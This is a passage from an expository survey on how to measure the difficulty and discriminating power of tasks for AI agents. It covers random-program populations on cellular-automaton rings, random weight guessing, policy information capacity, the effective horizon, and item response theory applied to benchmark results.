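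*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies the ideas behind Levin search to agents that must produce a new policy for a task no agent has met before. For such agents, the relevant difficulty is the work that remains given what they have already learned, so which of two environments is harder can depend on an agent's training.

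## Measuring both properties with thousands of simple programs

The measures based on policies depend on the simplest policy that does well, and in general nobody can find that policy with certainty. Hernández-Orallo therefore runs a large sample of short programs in the environment and looks at how their rewards are distributed. This approach starts from the rule of thumb that an environment is easy if many simple policies earn good rewards in it, and difficult otherwise. Because the tester generates the programs, the method works before any real agent has tried the environment.

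### From a policy population to a difficulty

The programs together form a policy population. The method has five steps:

1. Generate many random programs in a small language for policies.
2. Run each program in the environment for a fixed number of steps and record its average reward.
3. Estimate the Kolmogorov complexity K(π) of each program π by compressing it, and group the programs by complexity.
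4. Give each program the weight w(π) = 2^(−K(π)) / S, where S is the sum of 2^(−K) over the whole population. Each extra bit halves the weight.
5. Draw programs at random according to these weights, never the same one twice. Find the smallest number of draws, N, that gives at least an even chance of reaching a target reward.

The difficulty is log₂ N, so an environment that takes 1,024 draws has a difficulty of 10. The target depends on a tolerance γ (gamma):

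T(γ) = R_mean + (1 − γ)(R_max − R_mean)

R_mean and R_max are the mean and the highest reward in the population. If they are 0.4 and 0.8, the target is 0.8 with no tolerance and 0.7 with a tolerance of 25%. In full, the difficulty is

D(γ) = log₂ min {N : Pr[best of N draws ≥ T(γ)] ≥ ½}

With a tolerance of 100%, the target is the mean. If half of the weight belongs to programs at or above the mean, a single draw is enough and the difficulty is 0.

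Difficulty therefore measures how rare good programs are. Suppose the programs that reach the target hold a share s of the total weight. In a large population, the probability that N draws all miss is about (1 − s)^N, which falls to ½ when N is about 0.69/s. Each time s halves, the difficulty rises by 1.

### The bound from the shortest best policy

Let π* be the shortest of the programs with the highest reward. Hernández-Orallo proves that, with no tolerance,

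N ≤ 2^(K(π*)) × S

The proof considers only the chance of drawing π* itself:

1. The weight of π* is w = 2^(−K(π*)) / S.
2. N draws include π* with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − w)^N. Never drawing the same program twice can only raise this probability.
3. The expression reaches ½ when N = −1 / log₂(1 − w). This is never more than 1/w, which equals 2^(K(π*)) × S.

K(π*) is ħ, the complexity of the simplest best policy in the population. Taking logarithms gives D(0) ≤ ħ + log₂ S. If the programs are distinct and none is the beginning of another, S is at most 1, so the difficulty cannot exceed ħ.

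ħ was 5 bits for lock A and 25 bits for lock B. If S is 1 and only one program opens each lock, lock A takes 22 draws and lock B about 23 million, so the difficulties are about 4.5 and 24.5. The difficulty falls far below ħ when many programs succeed. If a thousand 25-bit programs opened lock B, ħ would still be 25, but the difficulty would be about 14.5.

### The environment response curve

The function D gives the difficulty of reaching each level of reward. Inverting it gives the reward to expect from an agent of a given ability θ. This is the environment response curve:

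ℜ(θ) = T(D⁻¹(θ))

An agent of ability θ does about as well as the best of 2^θ programs drawn from the population. At ability 10, for instance, the curve shows the reward that the best of 1,024 programs has a 50% chance of reaching.

The half of the curve below zero shows how hard it is to find programs with low rewards. An agent can do worse than the average program only by chance or by trying to. This half also describes a second environment, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, so the worst programs become the best.

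The environment discriminates between agents where the curve is steep, because a little more ability there earns much more reward. On flat stretches, agents of different ability get nearly the same score. The logistic curve of item response theory works in the same way, but it has a fixed shape and comes from the results of real test-takers.

### An agent on a ring of cells

Hernández-Orallo tried the method on environments small enough for a personal computer to run thousands of programs in minutes. Each environment is a ring of 21 cells that hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. These systems are called elementary cellular automata.

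One agent stands on the ring and observes its own cell and the two neighbouring ones. At each step it can stay or move one cell left or right. It can also leave a cell's value alone, swap it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. A 1 in either adjacent cell adds ¼ to the reward, a 1 in either of the next two adds ⅛, and so on around the ring, while the agent's own cell adds nothing. A ring full of 1s gives a reward of 0.999. At the start, 0s and 1s alternate, and a run lasts 300 steps.

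The experiment used four rules:

- Under rule 184, a 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0, and otherwise stays. The number of 1s changes only when the agent changes it.
- Under rule 164, a 1 survives only if its two neighbours are equal, and a 0 becomes a 1 only between two 1s. Without interference, the starting pattern shrinks to a single 1 within ten steps.
- Under rules 110 and 122, a 1 between two 1s becomes a 0, so the ring cannot stay full. Both rules also create new 1s next to existing ones, so it does not easily become empty.

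Hernández-Orallo wrote a small language called APL for the policies, with six instructions. Two move a pointer back and forth through the agent's past observations. The other four change the agent's choice of move or what to do with the cell, either by a fixed amount or by the bit at the pointer. For example, a two-instruction program can move the agent to the right whenever its left neighbour is a 1. Setting the cell to 1 takes three instructions, and setting it to 0 takes two.

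The population consisted of 1,900 random programs of 1 to 20 instructions, about 95 of each length. A separate program removed instructions that had no effect, and a standard compression algorithm then estimated each program's complexity. Only 1,349 of the programs were distinct. Hernández-Orallo also ran 100 random walks, which choose every action at random.

The first runs reset the ring for each policy.

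| Rule | Lowest reward | Mean reward | Highest reward | Mean of random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 110 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 122 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 164 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The rewards match what the rules do. Under rule 184, an agent that stays in place can fill the ring with 1s within a few dozen steps by repeatedly setting its cell to 1, or empty the ring by repeatedly setting its cell to 0. Under rule 164, an agent that does nothing gets an average reward of only about 0.03, because the 1s around it disappear.

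More complex programs earned hardly more reward on average, with correlations between complexity and reward of 0.03 to 0.17 for the four rules. The highest reward found up to each level of complexity correlated much more strongly with that level, at 0.70 to 0.94. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the highest reward so far can't fall as the tester adds more programs.

### Why random walks show so little

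Under rule 184, the random walks had rewards close to 0.49, while the programs had rewards from 0.01 to 0.99. Over 300 steps, a random walk sets cells to 1 about as often as it sets them to 0, so about half the cells in the ring are 1 at any time. A program of three instructions can set its cell to 1 at every step, and the effects add up. The gap between random actions and a short program is even wider for lock A.

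The random walks give a baseline. For three of the four rules, their mean reward was within 0.01 of the programs' mean. But they show little about how much better an agent could do. Random walks earned slightly more reward under rules 110 and 122 than under rule 184, although only rule 184 allows a reward close to 1.

The programs' rewards give more information, but their spread alone is hard to interpret. In further runs under rule 184, many programs scored close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and few scored in between. Hernández-Orallo found it unclear whether this meant high or low discriminating power. It was also unclear how difficult the environment was, because many programs reached 1 even though it is the top of the scale. The response curve deals with both problems by showing how much ability each reward requires.

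### The difficulty of the four rules

To measure difficulty, Hernández-Orallo used runs in which the ring was not reset between policies, so each policy started from the state the last one had left. The random walks were mixed in at regular intervals. These runs more closely resemble the situation of a learner that tries one policy after another, where the effects of earlier policies persist. Hernández-Orallo then repeated the runs with 9,500 programs, of which 5,922 were distinct.

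| Rule | No tolerance, 1,900 programs | No tolerance, 9,500 programs | 25% tolerance, 1,900 programs | 25% tolerance, 9,500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

In the smaller population, finding the best reward takes about 29 draws under rule 184 and about 480 under rule 110. The sample contains many short programs and many copies of them, so S is well above 1 and the difficulties can exceed ħ, which is only 5 for rule 122.

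The response curves show where each rule separates agents. With 1,900 programs, the curve for rule 110 reaches a reward of 0.70 at ability 3.1 and its maximum of 0.74 only at ability 8.9, so the rule hardly distinguishes between agents in that range. The curve for rule 164 is almost vertical at ability 8.34, where the expected reward jumps from below 0.39 to about 0.48, so this rule can separate agents just below that ability from agents just above it.

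A tester can use such curves to choose environments. Rule 184 suits agents with abilities up to about 5, and rules 122 and 164 suit stronger ones. An adaptive test uses each result to help choose the next environment, so it can concentrate on the range where the agent's ability is still uncertain. *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), a chapter about building tests, treats discriminating power as crucial for adaptive tests.

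Researchers can also use known difficulties to plot a curve of each agent's average result at every level of difficulty. In an example from Hernández-Orallo, the areas under two such curves are equal, but one agent does better on easy tasks and the other on hard ones, which a single average would not show.

When each policy starts where the last one stopped, its score no longer depends on the policy alone, since a good policy may start on a nearly empty ring. Under rule 164, the mean reward was 0.06 in these runs, half of what it was with resets. Hernández-Orallo could not rule out that some rings full of 0s were beyond recovery. Rule 164 allows recovery because an isolated 1 survives, so an agent can set one cell to 1, step aside and collect a reward of ¼ at every step. But a program has to set the cell once and then stop, which is harder to express in APL than repeating one action.

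### Simple patterns in difficult environments

Hernández-Orallo checked whether rules that produce more complicated patterns also make environments more difficult, using a ranking by Zenil, who had compressed the patterns that the automata produce without an agent. From simplest to most complex, the order is rules 164, 184, 122 and 110. Zenil and colleagues later got the same order with a different approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

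With no tolerance and 1,900 programs, the rules from easiest to hardest are 184, 122, 164 and 110. With a tolerance of 25%, the order is 110, 184, 122 and 164. Four environments are too few to estimate a correlation between complexity and difficulty, but rule 164 is a clear counterexample to the idea that simpler patterns make an environment easier. It has the simplest patterns and is one of the hardest rules at either tolerance. Most of its 1s die out, which makes its patterns simple and its rewards hard to earn.

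The negative half of the response curve is a stronger test because only the rewards change. If the agent had to surround itself with 0s under rule 164, the difficulty with no tolerance would be 1.11 instead of 8.81, or about 2 draws instead of 450. The automaton and its patterns stay the same, so the complexity of the patterns cannot determine the difficulty.

The complexity of the agent's actions was no better at predicting reward. Hernández-Orallo also compressed each policy's list of 300 actions and compared the compressed size with the policy's reward. The programs with the most complex lists had rewards that varied less, partly because relatively few programs produce such lists.

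### What a larger population changes

A measure of an environment should not depend much on how many programs the tester runs. Hernández-Orallo considers ħ unreliable for this reason and finds the difficulties "more robust and convergent", especially at tolerances of 5% and 10%. The results support this for some rules. At a tolerance of 10%, the larger population raised the difficulty by 0.12 for rule 184 and 0.56 for rule 122, but by 1.07 for rule 164 (twice as many draws) and 2.27 for rule 110 (almost five times as many).

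At 25%, the difficulty of rule 110 rose from 3.10 to 8.87, or from about 9 draws to about 470. This moved it from the easiest of the four rules to the second hardest. The other figures for rule 110 explain most of this change.

| Rule 110 | 1,900 programs | 9,500 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Highest reward | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Target at 25% tolerance | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty at 25% tolerance | 3.10 | 8.87 |
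| ħ | 7 | 15 |

The larger population contained a better program, which raised the target from 0.70 to 0.75, a reward no program in the smaller population had reached. The two difficulties therefore refer to different tasks. The response curves agree much better. At an ability of about 8.9, the expected reward is 0.74 on the curve from the smaller population and 0.75 on the curve from the larger one. A tester can avoid the problem by setting the target as a fixed reward, such as 0.70, instead of a percentage of the best result so far.

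Population size can affect difficulty even when the target stays fixed. For rule 164, the highest reward stayed at 0.50 and ħ stayed at 7, but the difficulty with no tolerance rose from 8.81 to 10.54. Dilution may be the reason. If only one program in the sample earns the highest reward, adding four times as many other programs makes S about five times as large and cuts the successful program's share to about a fifth. This can raise the difficulty by as much as log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3, although the environment is the same. A tolerance makes the target less likely to depend on a single program.

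ħ was unstable for rule 110 because it depends on one program. It was 3 in the runs with resets, 7 without them and 15 in the larger population. But for rules 122 and 164, ħ did not change at all with the size of the population, while their difficulties rose. The advantage of the new measure is therefore less clear than the results for rule 110 suggest.

### The choice of policy language

Hernández-Orallo warns that weights of the form 2^(−K) are more sensitive to the programming language than K itself is, because the shortest programs get most of the weight and a difference of a few bits matters most for them. With a suitable language, the weights can approximate any computable distribution. The warning is about weights for environments, but it applies equally to policies.

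Because difficulty is defined with a logarithm, changing the programming language has a limited effect on it. If a new language changes every program's length by at most c bits, the share of weight held by the successful programs changes by a factor of at most 2^(2c), and the difficulty changes by at most about 2c. But even a one-bit change in length could shift a difficulty by 2, and in the smaller population, with no tolerance, the difficulties of rules 122, 164 and 110 are less than 1 apart.

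Rule 184 shows an effect of this kind. Swapping the 0s and 1s and mirroring the ring leaves the rule unchanged, so filling the ring should be about as hard as emptying it. Yet in the larger population, with a tolerance of 25%, the difficulty is 3.68 for high rewards and 2.50 for low ones, probably because setting the cell to 1 takes one more instruction in APL than setting it to 0.

The unit of complexity also affects programs' weights, though not their ranking by complexity. Hernández-Orallo measured complexity in compressed characters, noting that each corresponds to about log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits because APL has six instructions, but calls this factor irrelevant because it is the same for all policies. In the experiment, each extra character halved a program's weight. If the weights had been based on bits, each extra character would have divided the weight by six. Longer programs would then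 have been drawn less often, and environments that require them would have looked more difficult.

APL also cannot express every policy. A policy missing from the language has no effect on the difficulty, even if real agents would find it immediately. The tester could use a richer language or replace the programs with randomly generated neural networks, but which policies count as simple would depend on that choice.

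### Blind search

N is calculated as if each draw were independent of the results of earlier ones, so it shares the main weakness of Levin's search as a model of real learners. Hernández-Orallo imagines an alternative, a map that connects every program to the programs that differ from it by one symbol. A learner could then move from program to program as long as the reward did not fall. Difficulty might be the length of the shortest such path to a good policy, but a different policy language would give a different map.

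Without such a map, two environments with equally rare good policies get the same difficulty, even if small improvements lead steadily to success in one and give no hint of how to succeed in the other. Hernández-Orallo suggests changing the weights to suit a particular family of learning methods, so that the difficulty would apply to learners that use those methods.

Counting draws also ignores how fast a program runs. This hardly matters in APL, where a program performs at most 20 instructions before each action. Hernández-Orallo's later measure, which counts computational steps, is more suitable for languages that allow long computations.

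### Cost and reach

The tester only needs to run policies in the environment and record their rewards, without knowing the environment's program. Hernández-Orallo therefore expects the method to work for real environments, robots and games against opponents whose policies are unknown. The definitions already cover environments with several agents, because they treat the agent in one role as the one being tested and the other agents as part of the environment. A later application used a game in which agents can be predators or prey and may need to coordinate.

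The main obstacle is the number of runs. The larger experiment took 9,500 runs of 300 steps, or nearly 3 million steps, for each rule. Each extra unit of difficulty doubles the number of draws, and Hernández-Orallo expects the amount of computation to grow exponentially in some richer environments and policy languages. The tester has to do these runs only once for each environment, because a library can store the response curve for later tests.

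The number of programs also limits the difficulty that the method can measure. N cannot exceed that number, so the highest measurable difficulty is 10.9 with 1,900 programs and 13.2 with 9,500. Lock B's difficulty, about 24.5, is far above both limits. Almost certainly, none of 9,500 random programs would open it, so all would score 0. The highest reward would then equal the mean, the first draw would reach the target, and the formula would yield a difficulty of 0.

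## Predicting difficulty from random play and look-ahead

Training an agent in an environment can take days of computation, so reinforcement learning researchers want to know beforehand how hard the environment is. Three of their measures require no training. Two sample untrained policies, much as Hernández-Orallo sampled random programs, and the third combines random play with a search through the next few actions.

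### Random weight guessing

A neural network can serve as a policy, computing an action from each observation using numbers called weights, which training normally adjusts. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights at random and did no training. They tried three small network designs on five standard control problems, with 10,000 networks per design and 20 episodes per network. The analysis took less than 20 hours on one computer.

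In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an average score of 195 out of 200 counts as solving the task. More than 3% of the simplest random networks reached that score. A tester who draws such networks one at a time needs about 33 draws on average to find a solution, and 23 for an even chance of finding one. The 23 draws correspond to a difficulty of about 4.5 on the scale of the previous section. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and doubt that it is a suitable test for sophisticated learning algorithms. The other four problems were harder.

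| Environment | Score that counts as solved | Best network without hidden layers | Best network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |

Oller and colleagues also sorted the networks by mean score, because the best score gives little information about how an environment separates agents. In CartPole, the means rise smoothly from the worst network to the best, so a learner can improve step by step. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, most networks share the lowest possible score, and an agent with that score gets no sign of which changes would help. The spread of each network's own scores is also informative, because it is small for networks that always fail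 or always succeed and large for those that succeed only from favourable starting positions. This spread disappears in a deterministic environment.

The results depend on the network design as well as the environment. Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to the input of each unit. In MountainCarContinuous, the best two-layer network scored 96.1 without biases and 74.2 with them, so none of the 10,000 networks with biases solved the problem. Oller and colleagues also left open how well their analysis predicts the performance of agents that learn.

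### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, took up that question with a measure that compresses the score distribution into one number. Let R be the total reward of an episode and W the policy's randomly drawn weights. The policy information capacity (PIC) is

PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | W)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the reward when the policy is unknown. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the policy is known. The difference is the mutual information between weights and reward, or how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward.

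A high PIC is supposed to indicate an easy environment, because the agent's choices control the reward. Suppose half of all policies always score 1 and the other half always score 0. The reward is uncertain by 1 bit, and knowing the policy removes all of that uncertainty, so PIC is 1. In a lottery where every policy has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, the reward is just as uncertain, but knowing the policy doesn't help predict it, so PIC is 0. The mean and variance of the reward over all episodes are the same in both cases.

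If both the environment and the policies are deterministic, the second term is always 0 and PIC is just the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they spread over different values. Replacing every reward r by 1 − r leaves PIC unchanged, so it doesn't depend on whether high or low scores are rare. For one of the cellular automata in the previous section, that replacement turned a hard environment into an easy one.

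Furuta and colleagues therefore added a variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with the best possible reward counts as optimal with probability 1, and this probability falls exponentially as the reward drops further below the best possible.

To test both measures, they ran 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each in 12 control environments. They compared the results with the average scores of many trained agents, scaled to make environments comparable. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with these scores, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the rewards and −0.35 for their entropy. PIC did worse than POIC. It better predicted the random networks' average scores, but those had a correlation of only 0.14 with the trained agents' scores.

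Twelve environments is a small sample, and both measures misranked tasks in a later test. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, used tasks whose order of difficulty they knew in advance. A robot arm with either one 1.65-metre link or two links of the same total length had to reach a target. Two joints are harder to control than one, yet PIC rated the two-link arm as easier. The reward was either dense, improving as the arm got closer, or sparse, improving only within 5 centimetres of the target. Learners usually find dense rewards easier, but POIC rated the sparse version as easier. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the errors come from using random networks, which explore poorly when good weights are rare.

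Furuta and colleagues named the distribution of random weights as their main limitation. The two locks show how much PIC depends on this distribution. Suppose the observation never changes. A network without memory then always presses the same button, so about half of all random networks open lock A in every round and none opens lock B. PIC is therefore 1 bit for lock A and 0 for lock B. By contrast, an agent that picks each action at random has the same tiny chance of opening either lock.

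### The effective horizon

The third measure uses random actions instead of random weights. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wanted to explain why learning algorithms that explore at random succeed in some environments and fail in others. They defined the measure through a simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". In a deterministic environment with A actions and episodes of T steps, it works as follows:

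1. List all A^k possible sequences for the next k actions.
2. Play each sequence and then act at random until the end of the episode. Repeat this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action for good.
4. Start a new episode, replay the actions fixed so far, and go back to step 1 for the next action, until all T actions are fixed.

With k = 1, the algorithm tries each action once, then plays at random, and keeps the action that did best on average. A larger k lengthens the look-ahead before random play begins, and a larger m makes the averages more precise.

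GORP fixes T actions, and each takes A^k × m episodes of T steps, so the total is T² × A^k × m steps. Writing m as a power of A turns this into T² × A^(k + log_A m). The exponent is the effective horizon:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of random endings that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal sequence of actions. Each extra unit of H multiplies the work by A. The name comes from a comparison with the worst case, where an agent has to try about half of all A^T sequences, so the exponent is the full horizon T.

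Suppose a lock gives a reward of 1/20 for every correct digit, but only at the end of the round. Random play averages 10.5 twentieths after a correct first press and 9.5 after a wrong one. About 20 random endings per action are enough to detect the difference, so with k = 1, H is about 1 + log₂ 20, or 5.3. Although the reward arrives 20 steps later, the agent never has to plan that far ahead, because the random endings show how the first press affects the final reward.

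### The same horizon for both locks

The original locks give a reward only for a complete code. After a correct first press, random play opens the lock with probability 1 in 2^19, so GORP needs roughly 2^19 random endings to distinguish a correct first press from a wrong one. With k = 1, H is about 1 + 19 = 20. Looking further ahead doesn't help, since with k = 20 the algorithm tries all 2^20 codes once. Laidlaw and colleagues show more generally that if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

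So both locks have an effective horizon of about 20, although "always press 1" opens lock A and the shortest policy for lock B has to contain the whole code. GORP learns each action separately instead of looking for short policies, and it gets no hints from either code.

A proof by Laidlaw and colleagues shows why no learner can do better on all such locks, so this is not a defect in the measure. There are 1,048,576 of these locks, one for each code. Every failed round looks the same and rules out only one code, so whatever order an agent searches in, some locks take about half a million rounds. Trying simple codes first helps with lock A but delays some other codes. Whether lock A is easier than lock B depends on how the agent searches, and the two measures are based on different searches.

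### What happened in 155 environments

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments, to find out which assumption fits real learning algorithms. It has 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes last from 10 to 200 steps. The researchers left out any environment where all sequences of actions lead to the same total reward. For the others, they listed every reachable situation, sometimes tens of millions, to calculate the exact average reward of random play after any action.

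In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent played perfectly by always choosing the action that gave the highest average total reward when followed by random play. These were mostly the environments where PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded within 5 million steps.

| Choosing by the results of random play is optimal | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 environments) | 80 | 24 |
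| No (51 environments) | 15 | 36 |

PPO's success rate was 77% in the first group and 29% in the second. A few steps of look-ahead before the random play were enough even in the 15 exceptions.

A smaller reward available early can make random play misleading. Suppose that pressing 0 first in lock A gives a reward of 0.75 and ends the round. Under random play, pressing 0 then has a much higher average reward than pressing 1, because random play almost never completes the code after a 1. Only a look-ahead of all 20 steps shows that completing the code gives a larger reward.

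Laidlaw and colleagues then used the effective horizon to predict how many steps PPO would need, and compared it with four earlier formulas. The rank correlation and the typical error cover only the environments that PPO solved. The last column is the share of all environments that a cut-off on the prediction correctly classified as solved or unsolved.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Typical error (factor) | Success or failure correct |
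|---|---|---|---|
| Trying half of all action sequences | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 63% |
| Visiting every situation by random play | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 72% |
| Look-ahead that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 75% |
| Number of situations, actions and steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Predicting success every time would have been right in 61% of the environments, and the first formula is barely more accurate than that. The effective horizon predicted PPO's results about as well as the results of another learning algorithm, DQN, which had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. But a factor of 31 is still a large error. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million training steps, while PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

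The evidence is also weaker for changes to the rewards. When Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the speed-up predicted by the effective horizon correlated with the actual speed-up at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The look-ahead formula that ignores later rewards predicted the speed-up less well for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

### Generalisation and chance

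GORP learns every action from scratch, while a neural network can reuse what it has learned. In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon implies about 5 billion steps of learning, and GORP took more than 80 million. PPO and DQN took fewer than 500,000, probably because they learn how to hit the ball once and reuse that skill in every rally.

What a network can reuse depends on the form of its observations. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) gave agents the same environment either as a short list of numbers or as an image. The situations, actions and rewards were identical in both versions, and so was every measure calculated from them, but the agents' performance differed greatly. Conserva and colleagues conclude that such measures alone are poor predictors of how well neural-network agents perform.

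GORP also struggles with chance, because it fixes its sequence of actions in advance (an open-loop policy) and can't adjust to what happens. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, changed the BRIDGE environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155. A new algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. SQIRL also starts from random play, but it trains a network to estimate the average reward after each action, so it can handle situations it has never seen. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

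The definition also had to change, because the old one refers to GORP. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the new version is the minimum over k of k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap in any situation between the estimated values of the best and next-best actions after a look-ahead of k steps. For both locks, this expression is 39 at k = 1 and falls to 20 at k = 20, so they remain equally hard under the new definition.

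### Agents that do not start from random play

A language model solving a mathematics problem is also acting in a deterministic environment. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a reward of 1 or 0 comes at the end. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in such an environment, it is always optimal to choose the action with the highest average reward under random play. The average reward after a token is the chance that continuing at random produces a correct answer. This chance is above zero whenever a correct answer is still possible, so an agent that always picks the token with the highest average never makes a correct answer impossible.

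Meeting this condition does not make a mathematics problem easy, since the silent locks meet it too. With 100,000 possible tokens and a solution of 100 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences, so a random ending will practically never be correct. In practice, He and colleagues start from a pre-trained model, which is more likely to produce sensible text.

The effective horizon allows for this, because GORP can finish its episodes with any policy in place of random play. Suppose a pre-trained agent presses 1 with 90% probability at every step. It opens lock A in 12% of rounds, and lock A's effective horizon falls below 5. If half of lock B's digits are 0s, its effective horizon stays close to 20. Laidlaw and colleagues tested policies pre-trained on human play or on other levels of the same game in 82 of the BRIDGE environments. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted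 how starting from these policies affected PPO's learning. But the effective horizon then depends on the starting policy as well as the environment, so it would differ for another model.

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, try to remove that dependence. Terminal agents carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. Fan and colleagues describe a solution as L steps, each of which applies a skill in a scenario, and define its difficulty as

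D = Σ [−log p(scenario) − log p(skill | scenario)]

The sum runs over the L steps of the solution. The probabilities come from a reference distribution that represents general knowledge of the world, and the paper suggests that an AI research agent could estimate them by searching the web. If every scenario has a probability of ¼ and every skill ½, each step adds 3 bits, so a 10-step solution has a difficulty of 30 bits. More unusual scenarios, rarer skills or a longer solution can therefore make a task harder.

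The formula is related to random play. For an agent that presses at random, each correct digit of a lock has a probability of ½ and adds 1 bit, so either lock has a difficulty of 20 bits. Fan and colleagues still measure how improbable a solution is, but they replace the random policy with a reference that has more information. Difficulty then depends on the reference rather than on the agent under test. It is also calculated for one expected solution, so it will be too high if the agent can find a shortcut.

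A test of this idea started with 500 terminal environments, which AI agents made harder over 15 generations. In every new version, a reference solution had to succeed and doing nothing had to fail, which excluded the most obviously broken tasks. Three models, Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then attempted the new versions. When the changes in each generation were medium or large, the success rates of all three models fell steadily to zero. For Claude Opus 5, a single change lowered the success rate by 7.1 percentage points if it lengthened the solution, by 4.7 if it made the scenario more unusual and by 4.0 if it required a rarer skill.

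Three different models agreed, which is good evidence that the changes add difficulty for more than one model. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because the check used success rates, not values of D. The starting set also wasn't independent of the models, since Fan and colleagues had kept only environments that Claude Opus 5 solved in at most half of its attempts. Once all success rates are zero, they can't show whether the next generation is harder.

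Other researchers predict success rates directly. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) studies predictions made before any agent attempts the task, across 17 agent benchmarks in fields such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. One useful signal was token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. The paper also found that AUC, a popular score for such predictions, can hide poor estimates because it depends only on their order. If two tasks have true success rates of 10% and 90%, a method that predicts 50% and 51% ranks them correctly, even though each estimate is off by about 40 percentage points.

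Large prediction errors can reveal flawed tasks. A task that agents solve far more often than predicted may have been in their training data, and one they solve far less often may be impossible. Krsteski and Meyer use gaps between expected and observed difficulty to find both kinds of flaw.

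## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from the results of real agents

Once real agents have attempted a set of tasks, a tester can estimate the tasks' difficulty and discriminating power from the record of which agents solved which tasks. Item response theory does this with the logistic curve from the first section, which gives an agent's chance of success from its ability θ and the task's difficulty b and discrimination a. The tester can't observe these numbers directly and must estimate them all from the same table of results.

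### From a table to a scale

The table has a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each cell holds a pass or a fail, or the number of passes if the agent made several attempts. Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and discrimination parameters that make the observed table most probable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, an early version of their study of video games, describe a standard procedure that goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum:

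1. Start with rough abilities, such as each agent's number of successes.
2. Treat the abilities as correct and find the best-fitting curve for each task.
3. Treat the curves as correct and find the best-fitting ability for each agent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If agents cannot succeed by chance, the logarithm of the odds of success is a(θ − b). Suppose a is 1 and an agent passes task X in 80% of its attempts and task Y in 50%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so θ − b is 1.39 for X and 0 for Y, and Y is 1.39 units harder than X. A weaker agent that passes X half the time should then pass Y 20% of the time. If it passes Y 45% of the time, no pair of difficulties fits both agents exactly, and the procedure estimates a pair that fits both approximately.

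The scale of ability and difficulty is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination parameter. The tester therefore has to choose a zero and, in the two-parameter model, a unit. *CWE-bench* sets the average ability to zero. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) also pulls the standard deviation of the abilities towards 1. The direction needs a convention too, because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination parameter gives the same predictions but ranks the weakest agent highest. So an ability of 1.2 in one study can't be compared with 1.2 in another unless the studies share agents or tasks.

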